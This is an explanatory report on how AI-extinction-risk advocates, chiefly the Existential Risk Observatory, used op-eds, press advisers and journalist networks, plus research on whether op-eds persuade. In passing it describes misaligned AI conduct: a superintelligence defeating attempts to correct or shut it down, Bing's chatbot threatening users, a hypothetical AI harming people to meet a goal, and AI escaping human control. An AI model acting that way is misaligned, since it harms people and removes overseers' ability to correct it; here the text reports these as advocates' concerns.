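# How advocates have used op-eds, media strategists and journalist networks to raise public awareness of AI extinction risk

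## Who campaigns on AI extinction risk, and why many stayed quiet at first

Since 2014 scientists, charities and activist groups have tried to persuade the press and the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. They write opinion articles, collect signatures from well-known researchers, hire press advisers and build relationships with reporters, much as campaigners on climate change or nuclear weapons do. The effort has grown since about 2021. Before then many people who believed in the danger preferred not to discuss it with journalists, and some still do.

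Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically limits humanity's future. Extinction risk refers only to the first outcome. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### What the campaigners claim

Developers train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they have little insight into how the finished systems work. *AI governance to avoid extinction*, from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that developers have "no robust means to steer and control their behavior". A system built this way might pursue goals that nobody intended. Researchers call such a system "misaligned", and they call the work of preventing misalignment "alignment". People can correct or switch off a misaligned system that is weaker than they are,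 but campaigners argue that a superintelligent one would anticipate the attempt and defeat it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list extinction from misaligned superintelligence first among the dangers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, before geopolitical instability and malicious use. People who hold this view want governments to act in advance because nobody could repair the damage afterwards. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), an outside summary, describes proponents as treating extinction or subjugation as a concrete possibility that matters far more than any other problem. Many AI researchers reject part of the argument or think the danger is too remote to matter now.

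The campaigns also use terms from public relations and politics. An op-ed is an opinion article in a newspaper or magazine by an author who is not on its staff. It is a form of earned media, which is coverage that editors choose to give, rather than advertising space that somebody buys. A media strategist is paid to decide what a group says to the press, who says it, when, and to which outlet. The Overton window is the range of views that a person can state in public without listeners dismissing them as extreme.

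### The groups

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is more than twenty years old. It says it does research and public outreach to help prevent extinction from superintelligence, though for most of its history it put research well ahead of outreach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known thinker, was among the first people to take superintelligence seriously as a danger.

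The cosmologist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which makes grants, runs educational projects and lobbies in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations. Its *About us* page lists biotechnology and nuclear technology alongside AI as its concerns. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is younger and narrower. Its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, describes CAIS as a San Francisco nonprofit for research and "field-building", which means training and equipping new safety researchers. Outsiders know it mainly for the short statement on extinction risk that it published in 2023.

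Otto Barten, a physicist and energy engineer, started the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) in Amsterdam in May 2021 solely to inform public debate, at first through op-eds in Dutch newspapers. ControlAI advertises to the public and sends cold emails to politicians, whom its staff then brief in person. PauseAI, an activist group, wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, spoke at a protest outside the AI company Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. The protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

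The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the writer Sam Harris had all warned the public about AI before the newer of these groups began work, in or after 2021. Even so, ERO estimated that a typical news outlet ran perhaps a few articles a year on existential risk from AI, compared with dozens to hundreds on climate change.

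### How publicity might reduce the risk

*Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory* (2021) gave the fullest early account of why newspaper articles should make extinction less likely. Staff at the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) reasoned that researchers understandably put research first, that most people had never heard of existential risk, and that no organisation they knew of specialised in informing the public. They expected greater awareness to bring more talent, money and institutes into the field, and to raise the subject's priority even among people who already knew about it. They also expected it to attract a wider variety of people, which would make the response to the risk more robust.

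Nearly every link in this chain, including the one from articles to awareness, was an assumption when ERO wrote it down. ERO proposed to measure awareness by counting articles in major Dutch outlets that used the words "existential risk" in a relevant context, and aimed for a 25 percent increase by the end of March 2022. But that count doesn't show whether anybody read the articles, believed them or remembered them a month later.

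ERO's later surveys measure awareness more directly, counting respondents as aware if they name AI, unprompted, among three possible causes of human extinction. This still differs from salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others. Someone can agree that AI might end humanity and still vote based on housing prices. It is also hard to show that an article caused a change. In a pre-post design, researchers question the same people before and after they see a message. Without a comparison group that sees no message, they cannot separate its effect from the effect of being asked twice.

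ERO's argument that awareness would bring in talent, funding and institutes rested on its stated belief and on the field being small enough for a few recruits or donors to make a visible difference. That is plausible, but most readers of a national newspaper could not become safety researchers or endow an institute. Making the risk a political priority depends less on specialists and more on voters, and on politicians hearing from them. ERO offered no evidence for either route in 2021. It also assumed that extra talent and money would lower the risk and not speed up AI development, as some of its colleagues feared they would.

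ERO said that there was little research on how to communicate these ideas and that it intended to do some. It chose newspapers over social media because newspapers left room for a careful message, while social media rewarded sensational ones, and because readers would extend some of their trust in the paper to the message.

### Misquotation and the ready-made story

Much of the early money and talent in AI safety came through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. The field also took on the movement's habits with the press. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism, a coordinating body for the movement, distrusted mass media. He compared publicity to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it is passed along. His example was "earning to give", which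 means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Its proponents had developed a detailed argument that accounted for a person's comparative advantage and for who would otherwise have filled the job, but headlines reduced it to joining Wall Street to save the world.

Vaughan drew another worry from a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt. Publicity that makes people aware of an idea without making them like it may win some supporters immediately but reduce the number who could ever be won over. If so, a bad article does lasting harm, and a long conversation or a conference is worth more than its small audience suggests.

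The Centre for Effective Altruism turned this outlook into practical advice in *What to know before talking with journalists about EA* (2019). It told members to decline on-the-spot interviews, to rehearse before accepting any interview, and to assume that a reporter might print whatever they said, since reporters in different countries understand "off the record" differently. The Centre worried that tight deadlines and the need for an interesting story could distort the picture even without bad faith on the journalists' part. Readers added that a person who assures a reporter that the movement is not a cult may well find the word "cult" in print, and that sub-editors, not reporters, usually write the headlines. One commenter concluded that people should usually avoid the media altogether. *EA will likely get more attention soon*, written for staff at the Centre and two allied organisations,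 acknowledged that most effective altruist groups had for several years made little or no effort to win coverage.

These texts concern effective altruism as a whole, and the argument applies imperfectly to AI, because "AI could kill everyone" is easier to shorten without distortion than a theory of career choice. *Revisiting EA's media policy* raises a more basic objection, that the case for fidelity assumes one correct version of the movement's ideas which the public can only spoil, even though members like to describe effective altruism as a question.

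ERO's own answer was the op-ed, which advocates write themselves, so a reporter cannot single out an unfortunate sentence or distort it to fit a half-written story. ERO also reported that more than 90 percent of the other mainstream articles it had seen on existential risk, a few dozen in all, were free of misquotation and hostile framing. That figure helps balance the worst anecdotes, but it is an informal judgment by an organisation with a stake in the answer, and an outsider reading a finished article cannot always tell what the interviewee said.

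### Publicity as an advertisement for AI

Another fear was that even accurate coverage could start a race, because some people who learned that a very powerful machine might soon be built would want to build it first. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), early safety advocates worked behind closed doors partly to avoid this. The article says that Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. Alton's *The end is nigh* adds that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first funder, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

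In 2023, advocates argued over whether to seek press coverage. Opponents pointed out that people worried about AI had founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which then built more powerful AI. A general or a minister who hears that AI is powerful and dangerous may remember only that it is powerful. Supporters answered that AI already filled the news, so another article about its dangers would add little to the excitement.

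This history is weaker evidence against newspapers than it first appears. An introduction to an investor is private, and Yudkowsky's influence on people in the industry did not depend on op-eds, so keeping quiet in public would have prevented little of it. Bostrom's book is a better example for the cautious side because it reached the bestseller lists.

ERO took precautions against what specialists call information hazards, true statements that could help someone do harm. Its staff consulted researchers at established institutes, modelled their articles on what those institutes had already published, and agreed to leave out technical details. Such rules can keep a recipe for a pathogen out of a newspaper, but they do less to stop the spread of the idea that AI may become extremely powerful, because the articles are meant to convey it.

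Existential Risk Observatory also looked for panic, depression, passivity, politicisation and the crowding out of other causes in social-media reactions to earlier articles in outlets such as *The Guardian* and *The Economist*. It found none of these to a significant extent, though that method would miss rare reactions. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. The man had written about existential risk from AI and, Transformer reported, had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. One case cannot establish that warnings caused the attack, and the climate movement has spread alarming forecasts for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

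### Crying wolf

By the middle of 2023, AI extinction risk had reached front pages and heads of government, and some people in the field began to worry that this success had come too early. They thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely still more than ten years away. If so, the public in 2028 would remember that famous scientists had predicted the end of the world, but would see useful software along with some job losses and misinformation. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would feel foolish, and advocates would find it harder to get a hearing just as the danger was becoming acute. These critics proposed stating uncertainty about dates openly and staying on good terms with researchers who study AI's present harms, since those researchers might look like the ones who had been right.

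Others replied that AI would keep doing startling things in the meantime, so nobody would think the warnings silly. The critics still worried that people might come to think a startling technology was safe if it was also pleasant to use. Advocates could also cite the movements against nuclear war and climate change, which held public attention for decades even though the worst had not happened. That comparison rests on impressions, and no one in the debate produced a systematic history of movements that warned for years and lost their audience.

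Experiments suggest that the fear of looking foolish keeps people quiet. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning of an unlikely, severe AI risk than of a likely, moderate one (average ratings of 3.56 and 2.96), although they had been told to treat both risks as equally important to prepare for. The fear has some basis, since participants in another study, including judges and lawyers, thought a warning less justified when the harm did not occur. All this comes from hypothetical scenarios, but two of the findings are useful to campaigners. Listeners blamed mistaken warners less if they had said at the outset that the risk was unlikely, and people were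 more willing to speak when others had already done so.

Whether a string of false alarms is worthwhile depends on who bears the harm. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that people should keep warning of improbable dangers, and that listeners should judge a warner's whole record instead of denouncing each false alarm. One reader replied that a false alarm may harm the shepherd only a hundredth as much as a wolf would, but harm his neighbours a tenth as much as a wolf would harm them. The shepherd therefore still gains by raising the alarm a twentieth time, but his neighbours lose by answering it, so the next time he calls nobody comes, even if there is a wolf.

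### Speaking plainly

Even people who did talk to politicians tended to discuss "downside risks" or current harms and leave out extinction, because they feared stepping outside the Overton window. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, calls this a systematic evasion. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying plan, says that its staff briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 of them backed a campaign that names extinction and calls for binding regulation. He thinks lawmakers need information far more than persuasion, because they already care about staying alive.

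Commenters on Alfour's essay were less impressed. One counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories; the rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. He searched for public remarks on AI by five signatories and found one speech about superintelligence. Another commenter thought that informing lawmakers might be enough to get them to sign a vague statement, but that passing a law that cost companies a lot of money would require persuading them. Alfour also cited two House of Lords debates in January 2026, which are evidence that ControlAI can get the subject discussed, but not yet that it can get a law passed.

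The commentator Anton Leicht still doubts that a popular movement is wise. He told Transformer that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and he fears that a clumsy mass campaign would squander both. Many groups have nevertheless turned to mass campaigning. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on how to tell their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

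MIRI's president, Nate Soares, thinks the old caution was partly self-defeating, because listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by his own opinion. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) cites as evidence the early reception of his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national-security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. Soares also reports that most elected officials declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet endorse it in public. A friend who had helped draft a California AI safety bill was surprised by the endorsements, but pointed out that plain speech working in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023.

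## How a small Dutch group got AI extinction risk into national newspapers

ERO was writing plainly about extinction in Dutch newspapers in 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had no famous members and no outside funding. Within about a year it had published four op-eds in leading papers, and its founder, Otto Barten, was urging people in other countries to copy the method. He described the steps in enough detail to show how an unknown group can persuade an opinion editor to publish a warning about human extinction.

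### Setting up

The founders first registered a foundation, built a website that explained existential risk to newcomers, and found a board, so that an editor or professor could look them up. According to the launch post of the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO), Barten had earlier founded and sold a start-up in smart charging for electric cars. The treasurer was an entrepreneur, and the secretary worked at a leading Dutch publishing house. ERO depended on its founders for money and labour. It recruited easily from the effective altruism movement, where Barten noticed that many younger members liked the idea of a public campaign even when some of their seniors did not.

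ERO next asked for endorsements from academics who already knew the subject. This was quicker than converting sceptics and gave the new organisation some respectable names, but it does not show that ERO could persuade scientists who did not already share its worries. In October 2021, ERO held an online conference with academics from Cambridge, Harvard and Groningen, the head of a climate organisation and a campaigner on nuclear weapons. The aim was for researchers to meet people prominent in public debate, and ERO's later events did the same on a larger scale.

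The launch post also advertised for a freelance press officer, preferably one with a strong network in the Dutch public debate. ERO hired a well-known former journalist and former member of parliament as its media strategist. This was an unusually good hire for a group that wanted to reach both newspapers and politicians, and probably the hardest step for others to repeat. In 2023 ERO was still paying a senior freelance public-relations adviser, and by then it also had a volunteer lobbyist.

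### Six op-eds

Barten wanted the articles to warn of existential risk from AI as explicitly as possible, within the limits the strategist advised. ERO's staff wrote them with the strategist and sometimes with an academic co-author. They then contacted journalists interested in the subject and submitted the articles. If a paper turned one down, they tried again.

ERO needed about six months, and many meetings with people who were usually sceptical, to get its first op-eds into leading papers. In 2021 *De Telegraaf*, the largest newspaper in the Netherlands, printed one, and the Amsterdam paper *Het Parool* printed another. An academic from a Dutch university co-wrote one of them, which ERO believed added credibility. ERO also paid for social-media campaigns, which reached about 300,000 people. The campaigns brought the articles more readers and let ERO compare responses to several angles,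 including AI, climate change, pandemics and the effect on a person's own life.

Two more op-eds followed in 2022, in a newspaper that staff of the Existential Risk Observatory described as large and reputable. One had a co-author from the Future of Life Institute. The articles made an alarming forecast but asked the Dutch government only for easy first steps, such as extra research on AI safety. Readers could support these steps, and editors could print the articles, without believing that AI might kill everyone.

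That made four of ERO's six op-eds printed in leading newspapers, which looks impressive for a group without a well-known author. The figure counts articles rather than submissions, so a piece that two papers refuse and a third accepts is still one success out of one. It therefore shows that persistence worked, but gives little idea of how often editors accepted a submission.

### Drinks with journalists

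Barten said the campaign progressed through a series of small opportunities, with a podcast leading to drinks and the drinks leading to another op-ed. ERO organised a social evening where journalists and other opinion leaders could talk to effective altruists who were worried about AI. This let guests hear the argument from several people instead of from one campaigner trying to get an article published.

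Then a prominent columnist at *NRC Handelsblad*, a national newspaper that Barten compared to *The New York Times*, wrote about existential risk from AI as a real possibility. The columnist's work on technology and privacy often set the agenda for other Dutch commentators. In *Please help us communicate AI xrisk. It could save the world*, from July 2022, Barten mentioned a leading opinion maker, apparently the same columnist, who had been sceptical until ERO began its work. Another journalist was planning a major article and offered to use his contacts to arrange a public debate. ERO also got a meeting with the chairwoman of the Dutch parliamentary committee on digitisation. Barten thought a published article led directly to a meeting of this kind.

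At about the same time, ERO received its first outside grant, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on existential risk. Staff took the grant as proof that at least part of the field supported informing the public.

The lesson ERO drew from these months differed somewhat from its original plan. Otto Barten reported that people mostly became informed in social, personal settings. He now saw ERO's task as informing the people who lead public debate, who would then inform everyone else. The debate leaders needed to hear accurate information from different sides and see that people they respected took it seriously. The op-eds still mattered because they gave these leaders a reason to meet ERO.

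The account is believable, because an article in a national newspaper gives a stranger some reason to answer an email. But it rests on the organisers' impressions and on conversations with people who had agreed to come. If it is right, it also casts doubt on ERO's way of measuring itself, which was to count every article equally. An article that helps the organisers meet and persuade one columnist may matter more than one that a hundred thousand people skim.

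### The Amsterdam debate

In the spring of 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) applied this lesson by organizing a debate at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a leading debate centre in Amsterdam. Its *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs to raise AI xrisk awareness* describes the event as a blueprint for others. Stuart Russell gave a talk by video link and took questions. A panel followed with two members of parliament, Queeny Rajkowski of the centre-right governing party VVD and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals. A civil servant from the interior ministry, a doctoral student in AI and Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute also sat on the panel. The moderator already knew the subject, and the panellists saw the prepared questions in advance.

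ERO expected the politicians to learn from the experts, and thought the politicians would come partly for the publicity. Free tickets for all 320 seats ran out. The evening cost less than 2,000 euros, mostly for the venue. Two senior staff members also worked on it full-time for about four weeks, though ERO's wording leaves unclear whether that means four weeks each or four weeks between them.

Both politicians asked for a follow-up meeting. A journalist in the audience said that AI existential risk "is now suddenly a thing", and another interviewed Russell afterwards for an article. ERO cautioned that the politicians had perhaps fifty other subjects to handle and probably did not yet understand the risk well, but thought they might make time for experts and use ERO's suggestions in parliamentary questions and motions.

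The full hall is weaker evidence of public interest than it seems, because ERO had promoted the evening in effective altruist WhatsApp groups as well as through the venue and a technology newsletter. Several attendees complained that there was too little debate because most of the panel agreed. ERO had chosen not to invite a sceptic, reasoning that the opposing view was easy to find elsewhere and that a sceptic might reduce the event's effect on policy. That choice may have helped ERO influence the two politicians there, but it also meant that neither they nor the journalists who might later have to defend the argument to an editor saw how it held up against a well-informed opponent.

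### Two articles out of nine

ERO announced early in 2022 that it had beaten its first target, a 25 percent increase in articles on existential risk and AI in Dutch national print media. It had counted seven such articles published in 2021 without its involvement, and its own two brought the total to nine, an increase of 29 percent. The base was so small that with one op-ed fewer, the increase would have been 14 percent and ERO would have missed its target.

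The measure had also changed. ERO had planned to count articles that used the words "existential risk", but its reported result covered print articles about existential risk and AI, so the original rule might have given a different figure. The increase also consisted entirely of ERO's own work. Staff wanted to raise awareness, but they could meet their chosen measure by writing two op-eds themselves.

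The later coverage is more interesting because other people wrote it. The *NRC* column appeared before ChatGPT made AI a daily news story, so ERO is more likely to have influenced it than most of what came afterwards. But a technology columnist might have found the subject unaided, and only ERO's account connects the column to ERO. Counting similar articles over the same months in, for example, the Flemish press would have given a rough idea of how much coverage the subject gets in a neighbouring country without such a group.

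Barten's claims about politics have the same problem. In 2023 he listed ERO's results as about ten articles in leading Dutch newspapers, one in the American magazine *TIME*, the sold-out debate and a parliamentary motion. Parliament passed the motion, which called for more research on AI safety and alignment, before the debate. ERO had asked for such research in its op-eds and had met several politicians and their assistants, so it may well have contributed. But by early 2023 a politician could have got the idea from many other places.

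In 2022 ERO had found journalists' interest generally constructive, but some later coverage was critical. In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, a long article for the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, Colin van Heezik (2023) portrayed ERO as part of an international lobby financed by tech billionaires. He named Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, as ERO's sponsor. Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, told him that talk of superintelligence distracts from existing harms and suits companies that want to avoid regulation. Van Heezik also called Barten a student, which does not match Barten's own account of his career, so the article is not reliable in every detail.

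The same article suggests that ERO's plain message had not been widely accepted in the Dutch debate. In June 2023 Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, helped start a petition asking politicians to take control of AI. He told van Heezik that his first draft had put more emphasis on extinction, but that he shifted the focus to bias, disinformation and privacy because fewer people would have signed otherwise. Two Dutch digital-rights organisations refused to sign even the softer version.

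### Expansion abroad

Barten saw no reason the approach should fail elsewhere. In 2022 he predicted that several years of consistent, coordinated and funded work in the United States would make it a mainstream opinion, in outlets such as *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, that AI could quite possibly destroy the world.

Before it expanded, ERO compared six countries on their need for more awareness and on its own capacity to work there. It judged need mainly by the size of the economy and the country's importance for regulation. The United States scored high on need and medium on capacity. China scored equally high on need, but ERO lacked the language skills and contacts to work there. The Netherlands scored relatively low on need, but ERO kept working there because it already had momentum. Britain scored lowest on need and was not a priority for ERO, yet its prime minister,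 Rishi Sunak, quoted a statement on extinction risk in a speech in October 2023.

ERO set a target of three articles in leading American media for 2022, but none of its pieces in *TIME* came out that year. TIME's *Otto Barten* page lists four, published in February and July 2023 and in May and November 2024. The first, which Barten wrote with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, followed the Dutch approach of pairing a campaigner with an academic and appeared three months after ChatGPT's release. ERO may have needed a year to get into the American press, but editors had also become much more interested in AI, and the dates fit either explanation.

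ERO later counted four pieces it had published in *TIME* and about 35 others in six countries. Only the *TIME* figure is easy for outsiders to check. Otto Barten also wrote for Salon, another American outlet, as his page there shows, and his online posts as otto.barten include an article for the *South China Morning Post* in May 2025. This is considerable output for an organisation of ERO's size, and it shows that the method could produce op-eds outside the Netherlands.

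ERO also took its events abroad. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it held an evening event with Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Existential Risk Observatory's announcement, *AI Summit Talks Navigating Existential Risk*, listed Yampolskiy and the member of parliament Sir Robert Buckland among the speakers. Another event, with the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, preceded the Seoul summit of May 2024. By November 2024, ERO had organised four debates where members of parliament and journalists from outlets such as *TIME* and *The Economist* met well-known advocates, including Tallinn, the sponsor van Heezik had named.

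This work cost more than the first Dutch experiment. In a funding appeal in November 2024, Barten estimated that $35,000 would pay for roughly two articles in leading media and ten supporting ones, or about $2,900 per article, though he acknowledged that he could not cleanly separate media work from ERO's other work. An event cost about $20,000, including travel, hotels and staff time, whereas the 2,000 euros for the Amsterdam debate had not included staff time. ERO had received only modest grants and had enough money for about five more months. The coordinated, well-funded American campaign described in Barten's prediction never quite took place, at least not through ERO.

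The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) also can't be credited with the change in mainstream opinion that Barten predicted. By the time its American articles appeared, ChatGPT was in wide use and much better-known people were issuing warnings. When ERO found in 2026 that more Americans were naming AI as a possible cause of extinction, Barten himself guessed that the rise was due to faster progress in AI and a summer of widely reported incidents with rogue AI systems.

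## What an op-ed does to its readers

In its first year, ERO measured its success by how many articles newspapers printed. Whether other groups should copy its method depends on how many readers finish a warning about AI and what they think afterward. Political scientists have run a careful experiment on op-eds about other subjects, and ERO ran two rougher ones on articles and videos about AI.

### Why advocates wanted the opinion page

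*The New York Times* opened the first modern op-ed page in September 1970 to let outside experts argue their views to the general public. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), which tests whether op-eds work, describes how placing them has since become an industry. In 2015 scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published 944 op-eds, 73 of them in top ten newspapers. An organisation without its own writers could pay someone $5,000 to $25,000 to ghost-write an op-ed and get it published.

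ERO chose op-eds because the writer controls the wording and because readers extend some of their trust in the newspaper to the message. Part of that trust comes from knowing an editor with no stake in the campaign chose to print the article. An advertiser can buy the same space, for about $50,000 on a weekday in *The New York Times*, but readers know the advertiser paid for it.

The editor's power has drawbacks for the author too, since editors can reject an article and usually write its headline. One reader of ERO's first results also feared that "existential risk" would become a buzzword that people attached to unrelated proposals, but doubted that a couple of articles could do that.

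### Four warnings in print

Stephen Hawking wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014) with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek. The British newspaper *The Independent* published it while the film *Transcendence*, with Johnny Depp as a rogue AI, was in cinemas. The four scientists argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They said AI's effects would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether anyone could. They compared humanity's preparations to hearing from aliens who planned to arrive in a few decades and replying that we would leave the lights on. They wanted people to think about the problem, and did not ask for a law or a pause. They named four non-profit institutes as almost the only places doing serious research on it.

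A notice from the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) said that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all on the advisory board of one of those institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Tegmark had also helped found another, FLI. The biographical notes under the article listed university posts and prizes but left out these connections, so most readers would have seen four eminent scientists without knowing that three of them advised an institute that might benefit from the article.

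*The Independent* put Hawking's name in its headline, as did other outlets. TechRadar's was *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, though the scientists had mentioned Apple's voice assistant only in passing, as one of several achievements that later ones would dwarf. The name of Russell, the only computer scientist among the four, appeared in neither headline.

Eliezer Yudkowsky took a very different tone in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which *TIME* published in March 2023. FLI had just released an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little, and wanted governments to shut down every large training run, cap the computing power anyone could use, keep lowering that cap, exempt nobody, including armies, and track all sales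 of specialised AI chips. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Journalists seized on that clause. Data Center Dynamics put it in the headline *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical AI more than a nuclear war that his own proposals might start. Some effective altruists were also alarmed. One complained that a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even on countries with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered on Twitter that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first and would have said so very clearly if he had.

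The article still reached a wide audience for an op-ed. A reporter raised it at a White House press briefing, in an exchange that reminded one reader of the satirical film *Don't Look Up*. ERO had favoured op-eds partly because it believed reporters could not pull an unfortunate sentence out of them, but reporters did so with this one. Writing every word of an op-ed protects its author against misquotation, but reporters can still accurately quote its most startling line.

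A month earlier, *TIME* had published a quieter warning, *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* (Barten and Yampolskiy, 2023). It began with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had threatened some users and declared its love to others. Barten and Yampolskiy argued that an AI as capable as a human at every mental task could improve itself, and that nobody knew how to change such a system's goals afterwards. In their example, an AI asked to make a universal vaccine might notice that a virus mutates inside people, conclude that fewer people would mean fewer mutations, and design a vaccine that made its recipients infertile. They also cited a survey in which nearly half of 731 AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

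Barten and Yampolskiy asked for little in their *TIME* article. They wanted technology companies to employ more safety researchers, of whom they thought there were about 100, and people in responsible positions to read books by Russell and Bostrom. Several free news sites reprinted the article in full, so it reached people who did not read *TIME*, but it had no sentence like Yudkowsky's that reporters could build a story on.

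In November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Barten made a more specific request in an article for TIME. He proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, whose signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to stop potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes in several countries would set that threshold. A company could continue training if it showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below about 0.002 percent, the level Barten said people accept for nuclear reactors. He addressed the article partly to the incoming president, and cited the worries of Elon Musk, Ivanka Trump and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson.

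One reader called the headline "There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem" clickbait because Barten had left the hardest question for the institutes to answer. Barten replied that *TIME* had chosen the headline. In March 2025, Barten and colleagues expanded the proposal into a 34-page paper, which he discussed on the London Futurists podcast.

All four articles were tied to something already in the news: a film, an open letter, a chatbot and an election. Other journalists wrote most about the two that featured a celebrity or an air strike. Four articles are too few to show that fame or shock caused the attention, and Yudkowsky also happened to publish while reporters were already covering FLI's letter. Wide coverage also doesn't mean that readers changed their minds.

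### An experiment with five op-eds

To test whether op-eds change readers' minds, Coppock and colleagues recruited 3,571 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned each person to read one of five published op-eds or to join a control group that read nothing. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups afterwards would almost certainly come from the op-ed.

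All five op-eds made libertarian arguments. One author wanted passengers to pay for railways through fares and fees instead of general taxes. Another accused politicians of bullying scientists who doubted alarming claims about the climate. Senator Rand Paul proposed a flat income tax. Of the other two articles, one recommended vouchers for veterans' health care and the other defended Wall Street bankers. Each article looked much as it had in the newspaper or magazine, with the original masthead and typeface, and participants spent two to four minutes on it. Cato employed two of the three researchers and paid the participants, but it had agreed to let the researchers publish whatever they found.

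Everybody then answered the same questions, mostly on seven-point scales. On the main question for each subject, readers' answers moved towards the author's view by between 0.43 points (for the climate article) and 0.92 points (for the Wall Street article). Their answers hardly moved on subjects their article had not discussed. This suggests that they had followed the argument and had not just become more libertarian in general, or more eager to please the researchers.

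A second experiment used 2,181 unpaid participants whom the researchers called elites, including journalists, congressional staff, law professors and bankers. Because this sample was smaller, the researchers dropped the climate article. Three of the four remaining articles shifted these readers' answers to the main questions by 0.41 to 0.79 points, while the article on veterans had no clear effect. Coppock and colleagues summarize the shift across both experiments as roughly half a point. A simple average of their figures is 0.68 points for the public and 0.42 for the elites.

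They also estimated how many people agreed with the author. They combined several questions on each subject into one score and set the cutoff for agreement so that exactly half of the public's control group agreed. By that measure, about 70 percent of the public agreed after reading the op-ed. Agreement rose less among elites, by 12 percentage points. The researchers had not planned this measure before they collected the data, and other reasonable cutoffs gave average increases as low as 6 points for elites and as high as 21 for the public.

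Ten days later the researchers questioned the participants again without showing them the article. About half of the difference between readers and the control group had disappeared. They questioned the public a third time after 30 days and found little further loss, although they had expected the effect to keep fading. They tentatively suggest that people first respond partly because the argument is fresh in their minds, which wears off within days, and partly because they have learned something, which lasts. In the experiment with the public, 84 percent answered the second survey and 69 percent the third, and dropout rates did not differ noticeably between groups.

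Political loyalty blocked persuasion less than one might expect. The arguments were libertarian, but Democrats in the public sample still moved by 0.58 points on average on the main questions, compared with 0.88 for Republicans. In *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), Yale University's summary of the research, Coppock said that "people read an argument and were persuaded by it."

A later note, *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, corrects ten mistakes, none of which changes a conclusion. Several are slightly wrong sample sizes, which are corrected in the figures above. The note also changes the average effects from 0.30 to 0.28 standard deviations for elites and from 0.50 to 0.52 for the public. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and a shift of half of one is large for a few minutes' reading. The note also corrects the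 reading times. Elites spent 17 seconds less on an article than the public did, not 25 to 45 seconds less as the paper claimed.

### What it costs to change a mind

Coppock and colleagues then estimated what an op-ed costs for each person it persuades:

cost per mind changed = cost of the op-ed ÷ (number of readers × share of readers who change their minds)

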